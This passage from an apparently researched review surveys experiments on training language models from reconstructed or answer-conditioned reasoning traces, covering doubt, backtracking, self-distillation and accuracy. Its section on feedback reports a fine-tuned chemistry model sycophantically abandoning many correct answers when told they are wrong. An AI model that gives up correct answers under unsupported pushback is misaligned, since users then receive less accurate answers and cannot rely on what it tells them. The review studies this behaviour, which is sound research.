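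An earlier experiment came closer to the missing comparison. In the weeks after OpenAI released o1, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li et al., 2024) proposed that models should learn from the whole exploration ("journey learning") rather than only from the direct route to the answer ("shortcut learning").

Each of the 327 problems had two traces, a shortcut and a "long thought", both built from search trees. A seven-billion-parameter mathematics model proposed several next steps at each point, and o1-mini judged whether each step was correct. The shortcut went from the question to a right answer through correct steps only. The long thought followed the same path but added detours into wrong branches, with o1-mini's explanation of what was wrong and a return to the correct path.

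Qin and colleagues ran the comparison on two students, both from the same base model but first fine-tuned in different ways. On 500 problems from the MATH test set, the first student scored 37.2% before the training, 38.6% after training on shortcuts and 47.0% after training on long thoughts. The second scored 29.0%, 34.8% and 42.8%. Both students solved about 40 more problems after training on long thoughts than after training on shortcuts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

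The sample answers include a real correction. Solving for a and b from the product of two polynomials, the trained model makes an arithmetic error and gets a = −3.5. It checks this value against another coefficient and accepts the false equation −16 = −10 − 7. At the next coefficient it reaches the contradiction 6 = 7, goes back, and finds the correct value, a = −3.

Both versions of each trace come from the same tree and share the same correct steps, so this design isolates the effect of the dead ends better than any of Li and colleagues' alterations, though not completely. The long thoughts are longer than the shortcuts and include o1-mini's explanations of errors, which are useful training material in themselves. Qin and colleagues also found that the raw long thoughts trained the model poorly, so they had GPT-4o rewrite them to flow naturally. They mention no such rewriting for the shortcuts.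 Some of the eight-point gain may therefore come from GPT-4o's prose or o1-mini's knowledge.

These long thoughts are also reconstructions, built by an algorithm that knew the correct path and chose where to put each dead end and when to leave it. The gain suggests that a trace can help a student even if its backtracking is scripted, as long as the backtracking responds to actual errors. The same group soon switched to distilling traces from existing models, which *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes as a cheaper and more reliable source of data.

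### Wrong answers at a larger scale

Li and colleagues' result on wrong answers has held up well. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 competition problems 16 times each. They sorted the traces into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, and trained four students on each set. On average over five mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. Their improvement from training was 94.7% as large, compared with about three-quarters as large in Li and colleagues' experiment. The pattern was similar with a different teacher and with science questions.

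The students did more than memorise the wrong answers. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved about 13% of the training problems before training and 34.6% after training on wrong traces alone. The variety of problems made little difference, as training on 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four attempts each. In another experiment, two larger students improved nearly as much when trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight as when trained on a random selection.

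Yu and colleagues' Behavioral Hypothesis is that distillation mostly teaches the student a way of working, which lets it organise what it already knows. This resembles "structure, not content", but refers to a different kind of structure. Their examples of reasoning behaviour are breaking a problem into parts, linking steps logically and sustaining a long derivation, and a perfectly tidy trace can show all three. Their main traces contain little searching, because Qwen3-4B wrote them with its thinking mode switched off, at an average of 1,337 tokens.

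The errors in the wrong traces were also small. In the example Yu and colleagues print, the teacher has to multiply a long row of fractions that mostly cancel. It cancels them correctly but starts counting from 2 instead of 1, and gets 503/2 instead of 502. They say that their result applies mainly to local slips like this one.

For self-correction, though, even a small slip matters, because every wrong trace contains an uncaught error and students might learn to miss errors too. Accuracy alone can't show whether they did, and Yu and colleagues did not count how often students corrected themselves. They repeated the comparison with thinking mode on, where traces contain many second thoughts, and the gap stayed small. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.5% after training on traces with right answers and 44.4% after training on traces with wrong ones. Experiments that prime models with wrong answers before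 reinforcement learning test the effect on self-correction more directly.

Yu and colleagues also compared training on NuminaMath solutions (426 tokens on average), their main traces, and thinking-mode traces (9,062 tokens). They used the standard loss, −log p for each token, and an alternative, −p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token.

| Student | Untrained | NuminaMath solutions | Non-thinking traces | Thinking traces |
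|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

*Average accuracy (%) on five mathematics tests, with the standard loss first and the alternative second.*

With the standard loss, all three students did best when trained on thinking traces, which favours traces that include a search. But training on non-thinking traces gave most of the same improvement. These students started from a low level and may have had to learn to answer in orderly steps, which Li and colleagues' student could already do. The three kinds of text also differ in length and authorship, and the students made fewer passes over the NuminaMath solutions, so comparing the columns gives only a rough estimate of what searching adds.

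The comparison of losses is cleaner because the text stays the same. NuminaMath solutions helped little or did some harm with the standard loss, as Li and colleagues also found, but they raised every student's score with the alternative loss. The harm from tidy text therefore depends partly on the loss used to train the student.

This happens because the two losses weight surprising tokens differently. The gradient of the standard loss, −log p, is the gradient of −p multiplied by 1/p, so a token to which the student gave a 1% chance gets a hundred times the weight it would get under −p. Yu and colleagues argue that in short solutions such tokens are mostly noise, and that the standard loss overfits to them. These tokens may also include informed moves, such as the 8 ÷ 3 in the 24 puzzle. But in a long search, surprising tokens often mark the points where the writer changes course, which the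 student has to learn.

The alternative loss should then teach backtracking badly, and all three students did worse with it on thinking traces. Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew to about 29,000 tokens, roughly double their length with the standard loss, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the model had not learned when to stop. Qwen3-4B-Base's answers instead shrank by half.

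## Experiments that show the trace writer the answer or suppress its doubts

Deleting or shuffling steps damages a trace after a model has written it. A reconstructed trace is coherent from the start, but the model that wrote it had already seen the answer. Several experiments from 2026 reproduce this situation directly by showing the writing model a solution, or telling it not to express doubt, and then training a student on the resulting traces.

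### Doubt when the solution is in view

Kim and colleagues first measured how seeing a solution changes a model's reasoning traces. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and chose 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model answered each problem under four conditions. It was given the problem alone, the problem with a correct earlier response and its reasoning trace, the problem with only the finished solution from that response, and the problem with a new response that it had written while looking at the full earlier one.

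| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Finished solution only | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response rewritten with the solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Complete response, with its trace | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

*Averages per response. The doubt words are Kim and colleagues' ten, and the last column divides their number by the length.*

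Seeing the finished solution, which gave the answer and an explanation in about 640 tokens, hardly changed how the model reasoned. Its traces were 8% shorter and expressed doubt almost as often for their length. The model still got 22% of its answers wrong with a correct solution in the prompt, so it wasn't simply copying. Most of the doubt disappeared only when the model could see a worked trace or a rewritten version of one.

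Kim and colleagues explain this by the amount of information in the extra text c, which they define as

I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

or how much c reduces the uncertainty H about an ideal response y* to the problem x. The more information, the less doubt. But their inequalities only show that the two middle conditions carry no more information than the complete response. They don't show which of the two carries more. A simpler explanation also fits: a model that sees a full trace can paraphrase it, while one that sees only the solution has to produce the reasoning itself, and does so in its usual way.

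This matters for reconstruction because closed models give outsiders an answer and perhaps an explanation, which is close to the second row of the table. A reasoning model can apparently fill in the missing trace and keep nearly all its expressions of doubt if it isn't asked for a neat one. Aneesh and colleagues probably got tidy chemistry explanations from Kimi K3 because they asked for short text in a fixed format.

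Asking the trace writer to express doubt is a poor substitute for natural doubt. When the prompt contained the complete response but requested a detailed trace with as much uncertainty as possible, the average rose only to 3,098 tokens and 31.4 doubt words per trace. Doubt words appeared at about 72% of their natural density, but a student trained on traces from a teacher given this prompt still lost much of its accuracy.

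### Fine-tuning on guided and unguided traces

To test whether the missing doubt matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the same model on 800 of its unguided traces and another copy on 800 traces it wrote when given the complete response. Every trace in both sets reached the right answer.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
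| Unguided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Solution-guided | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

*Accuracy (%). AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is the harder.*

Training on guided traces lowered the model's score by 35 points on AIME 2024 and by 27 on MATH-500, which it had nearly mastered before, while training on unguided traces changed little.

The paper prints two traces for the problem of counting the ways to place eight non-attacking rooks on squares of the same colour on a 9 × 9 board. The unguided trace discusses inclusion-exclusion and recursion before splitting the white squares into two independent blocks. The guided trace, as printed, goes almost directly to the split and starts counting. Both arrive at 40,320. As with 8 ÷ 3 in the 24 puzzle, the student is shown the right move without the search that led to it.

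However, the unguided traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000, so the second student trained on a sixth as much text. It may have learned to stop early on problems that need long working. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of doubt in the guided traces, but their comparison can't separate that effect from the effects of shorter traces or of steps the writer chose because it knew the solution.

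A companion experiment rules out the last of these explanations, because the trace writer never sees a solution. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, the researchers told five models to proceed directly "without expressing uncertainty or doubt". They collected 800 correct traces from each model and fine-tuned the model on its own traces.

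| Model | AIME 2024 before, best setting | Before, temperature 0 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0 | – | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

All five models got worse, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The test has only 30 problems, so Qwen2.5-7B's drop was just two problems, from four solved to two. The paper also uses each untrained model's best score across several decoding settings as the baseline, which can exaggerate the drop. At temperature 0, where a model always writes its most likely next token, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.0. If its doubt-free version also ran at temperature 0, it lost two problems rather than eleven.

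After this training, the reasoning models' rate of proactive correction (correction without a visible error) fell to about the level of standard models. An instruction about tone was enough to cause this drop, even though every training trace was correct and no writer had seen an answer.

### Seeing the answer and arguing towards it

Reconstruction often starts from a final answer alone. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest test of that case in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of traces for 935 mathematics problems, one from the problem alone and one with the answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only traces with the right answer and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

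On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 95.2%, the student trained on answer-blind traces scored 95.1%, and the student trained on traces written towards the answer scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the answer-blind student scored 71.7% and the other scored 44.4%. The two students did equally well on the easiest level of MATH-500, but the gap was about 20 points on the two hardest levels. This fits the theoretical argument that hidden information does little harm when the student can find the method for itself.

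Length does not explain this result. The median trace was 18,200 characters long when written with the answer and 24,700 without it, but when Lee and colleagues cut each trace written without the answer to the length of its counterpart, the student still scored 95.0%. This does not rule out length as an explanation in Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning test, where the guided traces were one-sixth as long as the unguided ones.

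The next experiment always showed the trace writer the answer and varied only the instruction. The student scored 90.7% when the trace writer was told to derive the result from scratch and reveal it at the end, and 93.7% and 94.3% with two more neutral instructions. Seeing the answer therefore lowered the score by about a point, and the instruction to argue towards it caused most of the drop. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that a trace writer still expresses most of its doubt when the prompt contains a finished solution.

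Lee and colleagues traced the harm to answers stated early in the trace. When the model had seen the answer, 47% of its traces stated it within the first fifth of the text, compared with 27% of answer-blind traces. A student trained only on these early-answer traces scored 64.2%, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Students trained on answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%. When the researchers deleted the line that first stated the answer in each early-answer trace, typically 1.4% of the text, the student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

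Deleting a line adds no dead ends, so a lack of dead ends can't explain most of this loss. The student seems to have learned to announce an answer before working it out. Lee and colleagues describe the traces as rationalisations without search, but they measured where the answer appeared, not how often the traces backtracked, and 18,000 characters is long enough to include plenty of backtracking. The student also wrote 29% more than the answer-blind student, and it produced no usable answer within the limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student.

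The penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models and correlated strongly (0.96) with how much more often each model stated the answer early when shown it. One of the eight was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that Kim and colleagues used. Training on traces written towards the answer raised its MATH-500 score from 79.6% to 82.4%, while training on answer-blind traces raised it to 89.7%. Kim and colleagues' guided traces had lowered the same model's score by 27 points. The model's scores before training differ by almost 13 points between the two experiments, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, at least for this model, giving the trace writer a complete trace to paraphrase seems to produce much worse training text than giving it only the answer.

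Showing the answer only as a last resort is safer but still harmful. Lee and colleagues followed STaR and showed Qwen3-8B the answer only for problems it had failed. The model scored 91.2% after training on the mixed set, in which nearly half the traces came from hints, compared with 95.2% after training only on its unaided successes. The extra problems that the hints added didn't make up for the damage.

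### Planning the trace before writing it

If the prompt has to include the answer, a natural precaution is to tell the trace writer not to mention it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, using questions from an online chat service. Each answer was a whole written response, and a model had to write the reasoning that might have led to it.

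They measured the answer's influence on the trace, which they call anchoring, in three ways. One counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the trace. Another measures how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the trace. The third, trajectory anchoring, compares the writer's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

A = average over t of [ H(Rₜ | Q, R₁ … Rₜ₋₁) − H(Rₜ | Q, A, R₁ … Rₜ₋₁) ]

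Here Q is the question, R is the trace, H is the entropy of the next-token prediction, and the A inside the brackets is the answer. A large value means the answer influenced the writer even where none of the answer's words appeared.

Telling the model to hide the answer lowered the word-overlap score slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear when they try not to. The scores suggest that the traces depended more on the answer, but they can't show that the model was monitoring itself as those people do.

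Their remedy is to have the model first write a skeleton, a list of steps with labels such as "plan", "inference", "branch" and "backtrack". The skeleton includes instructions such as "calculate the ratio" but not their results. The model then writes the trace from the skeleton, with the answer still in view. Trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3. In a further version, they fine-tune the trace writer to follow the format reliably.

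On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% before this training and 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-visible traces. Hiding the answer gave 35.0%, the skeleton 40.0% and the fine-tuned skeleton writer 44.2%, so the best version recovered about 30% of the loss. The comparison includes no student trained on answer-blind traces, and the training questions contained little competition mathematics, so much of the 37-point fall may come from the subject matter.

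A smaller comparison on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark of open-ended questions, does include original traces. A student trained on them scored 45.2, slightly above the 44.0 for ordinary reconstructions but below the 48.2 and 55.1 for the two skeleton versions. Since the skeleton's labels include branching and backtracking, it isn't clear whether the skeleton versions' higher scores came from traces that depended less on the answer or from restoring some search.

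Lee and colleagues' instruction to withhold the answer until the end worked much better than Peng and colleagues' instruction. Lee's prompt also told the model to derive everything from scratch, and the model had only a short mathematical answer to ignore. Peng's model was shown an entire response, which is closer to the conditions that removed most of the doubt in Kim and colleagues' test.

### Self-distillation with a teacher that has read the solution

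On-policy self-distillation lets the student practise on its own mistakes. The student writes a response y to a problem x, and the teacher, with extra information c in its prompt, gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces the difference:

loss = Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Kim and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a problem and rewards the correct ones. GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. When the teacher was given a complete response, self-distillation lowered accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. Accuracy still fell, but by less, when the teacher was given only the finished solution. By GPT-5.4's count, expressions of doubt fell from 21.4 per response to 9.2 after self-distillation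 and rose to 24.4 after GRPO. The teacher's predictions differed from the student's especially often at these words. At "Hmm", the difference was up to 6.8 times the average.

One AIME problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The self-distilled model correctly works out that the top row's digits sum to 8 and that each column's digits sum to 9. It then drops the condition on the top row, counts ten possibilities for each column, and multiplies them to get 1,000. This is silent divergence, since no line contradicts the one before it. Trying a top row of three zeros would have exposed the error, because the columns then add up to 27. The model trained with GRPO kept the condition and found the right answer, 45.

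*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) independently found the same kind of damage. Five Qwen3 and OLMo models' average scores over three competitions fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. In the most useful control, Qwen3-1.7B learned from a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. The student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw a solution. Both runs cut off training responses at 4,096 tokens, so the short limit alone can't explain the loss. A teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw a full solution.

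The students wrote fewer phrases of verification, backtracking and hedging, even after Kaur and colleagues adjusted for length. The students matched or beat the original models when the test limited responses to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. They fell behind at limits above 32,000 tokens, where thinking longer still helped the original models but no longer helped the students.

Other experiments found the opposite effect on doubt. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), Qwen3-4B used doubt words more often as self-distillation went on, and its wrong answers contained more of them than its right ones. *E²-OPSD* (2026) reports that a teacher that has read the answer can make the student too uncertain, and attributes this failure to a loss with the two distributions in the KL term swapped. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that reasoning grew longer, and accuracy was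 highest, when the teacher's prompt kept the model's own thinking trace. When the trace was removed, the student's thinking shrank towards zero. Kim and colleagues found the reverse, with the complete response doing more damage than the finished solution. An informed teacher therefore doesn't always remove doubt, and the outcome depends on the exact loss and on what the teacher's prompt contains.

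### Penalising the words themselves

Self-distillation changes many things at once, so Kim and colleagues also tried to suppress doubt and nothing else. GRPO gives each token an advantage, which is positive if the response did better than the others for the same problem. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten doubt words, the researchers replaced its advantage A with

min(A, −0.5)

so that training discouraged the word even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and its scores lower, though less so than with self-distillation.

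This is better evidence of cause than the earlier comparisons, because no teacher or solution is involved. But the list includes "check", "might" and "likely", which have ordinary uses, so the penalty also applies to parts of good responses. A run that penalised ten equally common neutral words would show how much harm comes from that disruption alone. The responses are also shorter, so length may again be a confound.

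*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* reports a similar experiment without any training, which blocked nine of the words while two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were answering. Performance dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "let me verify" instead, so neither experiment removed doubt completely.

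### Narrow tasks and varied ones

Self-distillation's developers had earlier reported that it gave higher accuracy than GRPO on chemistry questions and programming problems, with shorter responses and fewer doubt words. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between those results and their own to task coverage, meaning how varied the training problems are and how far the test differs from them. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six types, and the programming set uses the same 131 problems for training and testing. Their own mathematics set has 14,000 different problems, and they test on other problems.

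To check this, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored lower than GRPO even on the training problems. On unseen problems from AIME 2024 and MATH-500, GRPO improved as the training set grew. Self-distillation lowered scores on these problems the most when the training set was smallest, and even after training on the full set, the model scored lower than it had before training.

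So suppressing doubt helped on a small set of repeated problems and hurt on new ones. The benefit on repeated problems is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can memorise the answers to 128 problems and recite them without needing to express doubt. Difficulty probably matters too. After self-distillation on the full set, the same model was tested on two sets of problems that were new to it. Its score rose from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023, with responses about half as long, but fell from 25% to 23% on the harder AIME.

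Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that traces written towards a known solution also harmed programming, reducing the share of problems solved on one test from 68.3% to 58.8%. They found no clear harm on multiple-choice questions, and suggest this is because choosing an option takes little derivation. But Peng and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B's score fall from 58.1% to 49.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that Lee and colleagues also used. In Lee and colleagues' version of the test, the untrained model scored only 41.9%, so its score may have had less room to fall.

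Showing the trace writer the answer can even help the student. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, trained Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining facts from several documents, with the documents in the prompt. The model answered 42.6% of new questions correctly after training on its own correct traces, and 51.0% after training with STaR's method, which also did better on two similar sets of questions. STaR's hints add questions that the model had failed, so the two students trained on different material. The task also differs from competition mathematics because a writer who knows the answer can support each step with a passage that the student can see too, so less of the reasoning depends on information that the student lacks.

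## How one student behaves after training on single-pass traces

Most of the experiments so far compare accuracy, which doesn't show what a student does after it makes a mistake. Aneesh and colleagues tested this directly in their chemistry study. They trained Qwen3-8B on the 40,000 explanations that Kimi K3 wrote while it could see the product. They then counted how often the student reconsidered, asked it to reconsider more, and told it that its answers were wrong.

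The reactions come from US patents. The ingredients in the question and the product in the answer are both written in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. An answer is correct only if it describes exactly the recorded molecule. The test set has 5,000 reactions that were not in the training data.

### Backtracking before and after

| Text | Traces with any backtracking phrase (%) | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
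|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 100 | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's explanations (the training text) | 10.6 | 0.23 |
| Student after fine-tuning | 12.6 | 0.27 |
| After one round of self-training | 13.6 | 0.32 |
| After two rounds | 14.6 | 0.33 |

Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model before this training, and it averaged about 3,900 tokens and roughly 47 backtracking phrases per response. Afterwards it averaged about 500 tokens and used one such phrase in every seven or eight responses, which almost exactly matched its training text. The test prompt still included instructions to revise its reasoning and try another path if its product seemed implausible.

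Aneesh and colleagues have not checked their phrase list against human judgements. It includes "instead", "rather than" and "reverse", which are common in explanations of reactions, so some of the few remaining matches may not be backtracking. The list also depends heavily on "wait", but without that word the untrained model still produces 6.2 phrases per 1,000 tokens, and no plausible error in the list would explain a fall from that rate to 0.27.

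The untrained model's frequent backtracking had helped it little on this task, where it predicted 1.2% of products correctly. Worked examples in the prompt taught it the answer format, but its accuracy stayed at 1–2%, and more than half of its valid answers copied the starting material. A model that knows so little about reactions has nothing to check its guesses against. The student therefore lost a habit that had not yet been useful here, and it is unclear whether backtracking would have become useful once the student had learned some chemistry.

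The cause of the loss is also uncertain, because the prompt both showed Kimi K3 the product and asked for concise text. Aneesh and colleagues did not train the obvious control, a student that learns from traces Kimi K3 wrote without seeing the product. That student would have had much less training data. Kimi K3 gets 57.4% of the test reactions right when it can't see the product, and only 2.6% of the reductions, so about four in ten training reactions would probably have had no correct trace at the first attempt.

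A physics experiment suggests what such a control might show. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on correct original traces from a larger open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The student's backtracking fell from 24.2 to 14.4 phrases per trace even though its traces grew longer, so the rate per 1,000 tokens roughly halved, from 3.4 to 1.7. The researchers checked their phrase patterns by hand on over 400 traces. The student's accuracy on problems like those in its training rose from 39.4% to 58.4%. Training on original traces can evidently reduce backtracking too, but this drop was much smaller than the 44-fold drop in the chemistry student. The comparison is rough because the subject, the models and the phrase list all differ.

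### What self-training added

Fine-tuning on the explanations raised the student's accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%. Aneesh and colleagues then continued training without the teacher. In the first round of self-training, the student attempted each training reaction eight times and trained on its correct traces, which raised accuracy to 38.9%. In the second, it made 16 attempts per reaction, and the researchers paired a correct trace with the wrong one whose product looked most like the right answer. They trained the student to prefer the correct trace (a method called direct preference optimisation), which raised accuracy to 42.8%.

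The second gain is less certain than the first. In 10–19% of responses, depending on the stage, the student gave its answer without closing the thinking section. If only answers given after that section count, the three scores are 26.2%, 34.5% and 34.9%, and the second round's gain is not significant.

Neither round had much chance of restoring backtracking. Both rewarded correct answers and could only reinforce kinds of reasoning the student already produced. The first round also discarded 5,691 correct traces, about one in nine, for being too long, and traces with backtracking were probably over-represented among them.

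Self-training mostly made the student more consistent. After fine-tuning alone, the student solved 28.7% of reactions in the repeated-sampling test with a single attempt, and 63.8% had at least one right answer among nine attempts. After both rounds, the single-attempt score had risen by almost 13 points to 41.6%, while the nine-attempt score had risen by only about four points to 67.9%.

### Asking the student to reconsider

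If the right product is often within reach, comparing alternatives within one trace should help the student find it more often. Aneesh and colleagues tested three extra instructions: commit to the first well-supported answer, consider at least two plausible products, or think carefully and at length. None of them significantly improved accuracy at any stage, and most of the changes were losses, the largest about one point. When told to think at length, the freshly fine-tuned student wrote only 651 tokens of reasoning, compared with 488 by default.

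Part of the loss at that first stage came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Among readable answers, the instruction to think at length was associated with a gain of 1.15 points, a small sign that more thought helped. The gain is barely significant on its own, and it disappeared after self-training.

Instructing the student to consider at least two products raised its use of backtracking phrases 2.4-fold. To check whether it was also considering more candidates, the researchers extracted the molecules it wrote while reasoning, leaving out those in the question. The share of traces that moved from one structure to a different one was 8.0% by default and 7.8% with the instruction. The student may have discussed some alternatives in words without writing out their structures, but this is better evidence than the phrase count alone that the added phrases did not reflect real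 reconsideration. Some other models, by contrast, do benefit from such cues.

When the student did change structures by default, it switched to the recorded product about four times as often as it switched away from it. But most changes were between two other structures, and some of those were only intermediate steps in a mechanism.

Taking the most common answer from nine separate attempts raised the fine-tuned student's accuracy from 28.7% to 46.1%, more than both rounds of self-training achieved with a single attempt. The student could generate competing answers, but it rarely did so within a single trace.

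### Telling the student that it is wrong

In the feedback tests, the student received a second message after each answer, whether or not the answer was right. The message asked neutrally for a review, suggested that "there may be an issue", or stated that the answer was incorrect. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a single rate of changed answers includes both corrections and capitulations, so the table reports the two separately.

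| What followed the first answer | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers rescued (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review | 5.7 / 3.2 / 3.6 | 1.3 / 1.1 / 1.8 |
| Hint of a possible issue | 10.6 / 7.8 / 11.7 | 2.8 / 2.9 / 3.9 |
| Statement that the answer is wrong | 31.0 / 21.5 / 32.3 | 6.3 / 6.0 / 6.4 |
| No message, a fresh attempt instead | 41.8 / 28.0 / 25.1 | 17.2 / 17.7 / 17.4 |

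*The three figures are for the student after fine-tuning, after one round of self-training and after two.*

When told flatly that an answer was wrong, the student abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, and argue that an ideal model would ignore a message that carries no chemical information. That standard is a little strict, since people who tell a model it is wrong are often right. The low correction rate is the more serious problem, because a fresh attempt at the same reaction corrected about 17% of wrong answers. After the second round of self-training, a fresh attempt also lost fewer right answers, so the student would have done better on both counts by starting again without the earlier conversation.

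The student also wrote far more backtracking phrases under this pressure, 4.9 per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning instead of the usual 0.27. Some of these may only echo the message, because the list of phrases counted includes statements that something is wrong or incorrect.

The message asked the student to work out where its reasoning had gone wrong, but Qwen3's chat template deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The student could see only its final answer, which made the test harder than it looks. The results therefore show how the student responds to an objection, but not whether it could find a mistake in its own working if the working were still there.

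Aneesh and colleagues did not give the untrained Qwen3-8B the same feedback, so they can't show that the training caused this behaviour. The comparison would have been weak anyway, because the untrained model's 1.2% accuracy left it only about 60 right answers to abandon.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) provides a partial benchmark from ordinary chat models challenged on trivia questions. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 18% of its right answers and corrected 19% of its wrong ones, while Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 32% and corrected 33%. By that standard, the chemistry student gives up its answers about as readily as other models of its size but corrects far fewer of its mistakes when it does.

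*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B itself, with thinking switched off, on four-option questions. When challenged without a reason and allowed 1,024 tokens to reply, the model abandoned 12.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.1% of its wrong ones. But with four options, a random switch away from a wrong answer is right a third of the time, whereas the chemistry student has to write out an entire molecule. Ordinary models can do as badly as the student on open-ended questions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined short-answer errors that remained after one request to answer again. In replications on four models, every follow-up that did not include an answer corrected fewer than 15% of them. The student's 6% rescue rate may therefore not be unusual, and its own fresh attempts remain the fairest comparison.

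The student's net loss from being told it was wrong grew from 3.7 points to 9.2 during self-training, mostly because the student became more accurate and so had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. If the final student had changed its answers at the same rates as the first, its higher accuracy alone would have raised the loss to about 7.6 points. The study also concludes from this growth that self-training made the student more fragile, but the share of right answers it abandoned hardly changed between the first and final stages (31.0% and 32.3%) and was lowest in between.

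### A stronger student on the same traces

The same 40,000 explanations worked far better on a larger model, raising Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above Kimi K3's 57.4%. Two further rounds of self-training brought it to 79.6%, a difference within the noise. So the tidy text alone does not explain the small student's accuracy ceiling, which the researchers attribute to what Qwen3-8B had learned before fine-tuning.

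Part of the benefit came from shorter responses. Before fine-tuning, the larger model finished its reasoning within the 16,384-token limit in only 41% of responses, and 54% of those were correct. After fine-tuning on single-pass traces, it answered within a few hundred tokens, so it no longer reached the limit before finishing.

The student's lead over the teacher is less impressive than it looks, because about 70% of it comes from reductions, oxidations and deprotections (reactions that remove a protective group), where the dataset usually leaves out the chemical that drives the change. Without it, Kimi K3 tends to answer that nothing happens, while the student had learned from the training set that something always does. On reactions that form carbon–carbon bonds, student and teacher were almost level, at 82.6% and 81.9%.

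The training and test reactions also come from the same collection and the same few classes, and a loss of doubt does little harm on such a narrow range of tasks. Harder or less familiar chemistry might reveal harm that this test can't. Aneesh and colleagues didn't run any of the backtracking or feedback tests on the larger student, so despite its accuracy, it may abandon correct answers just as easily when challenged.

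## Students trained on reconstructed traces compared with students trained on originals

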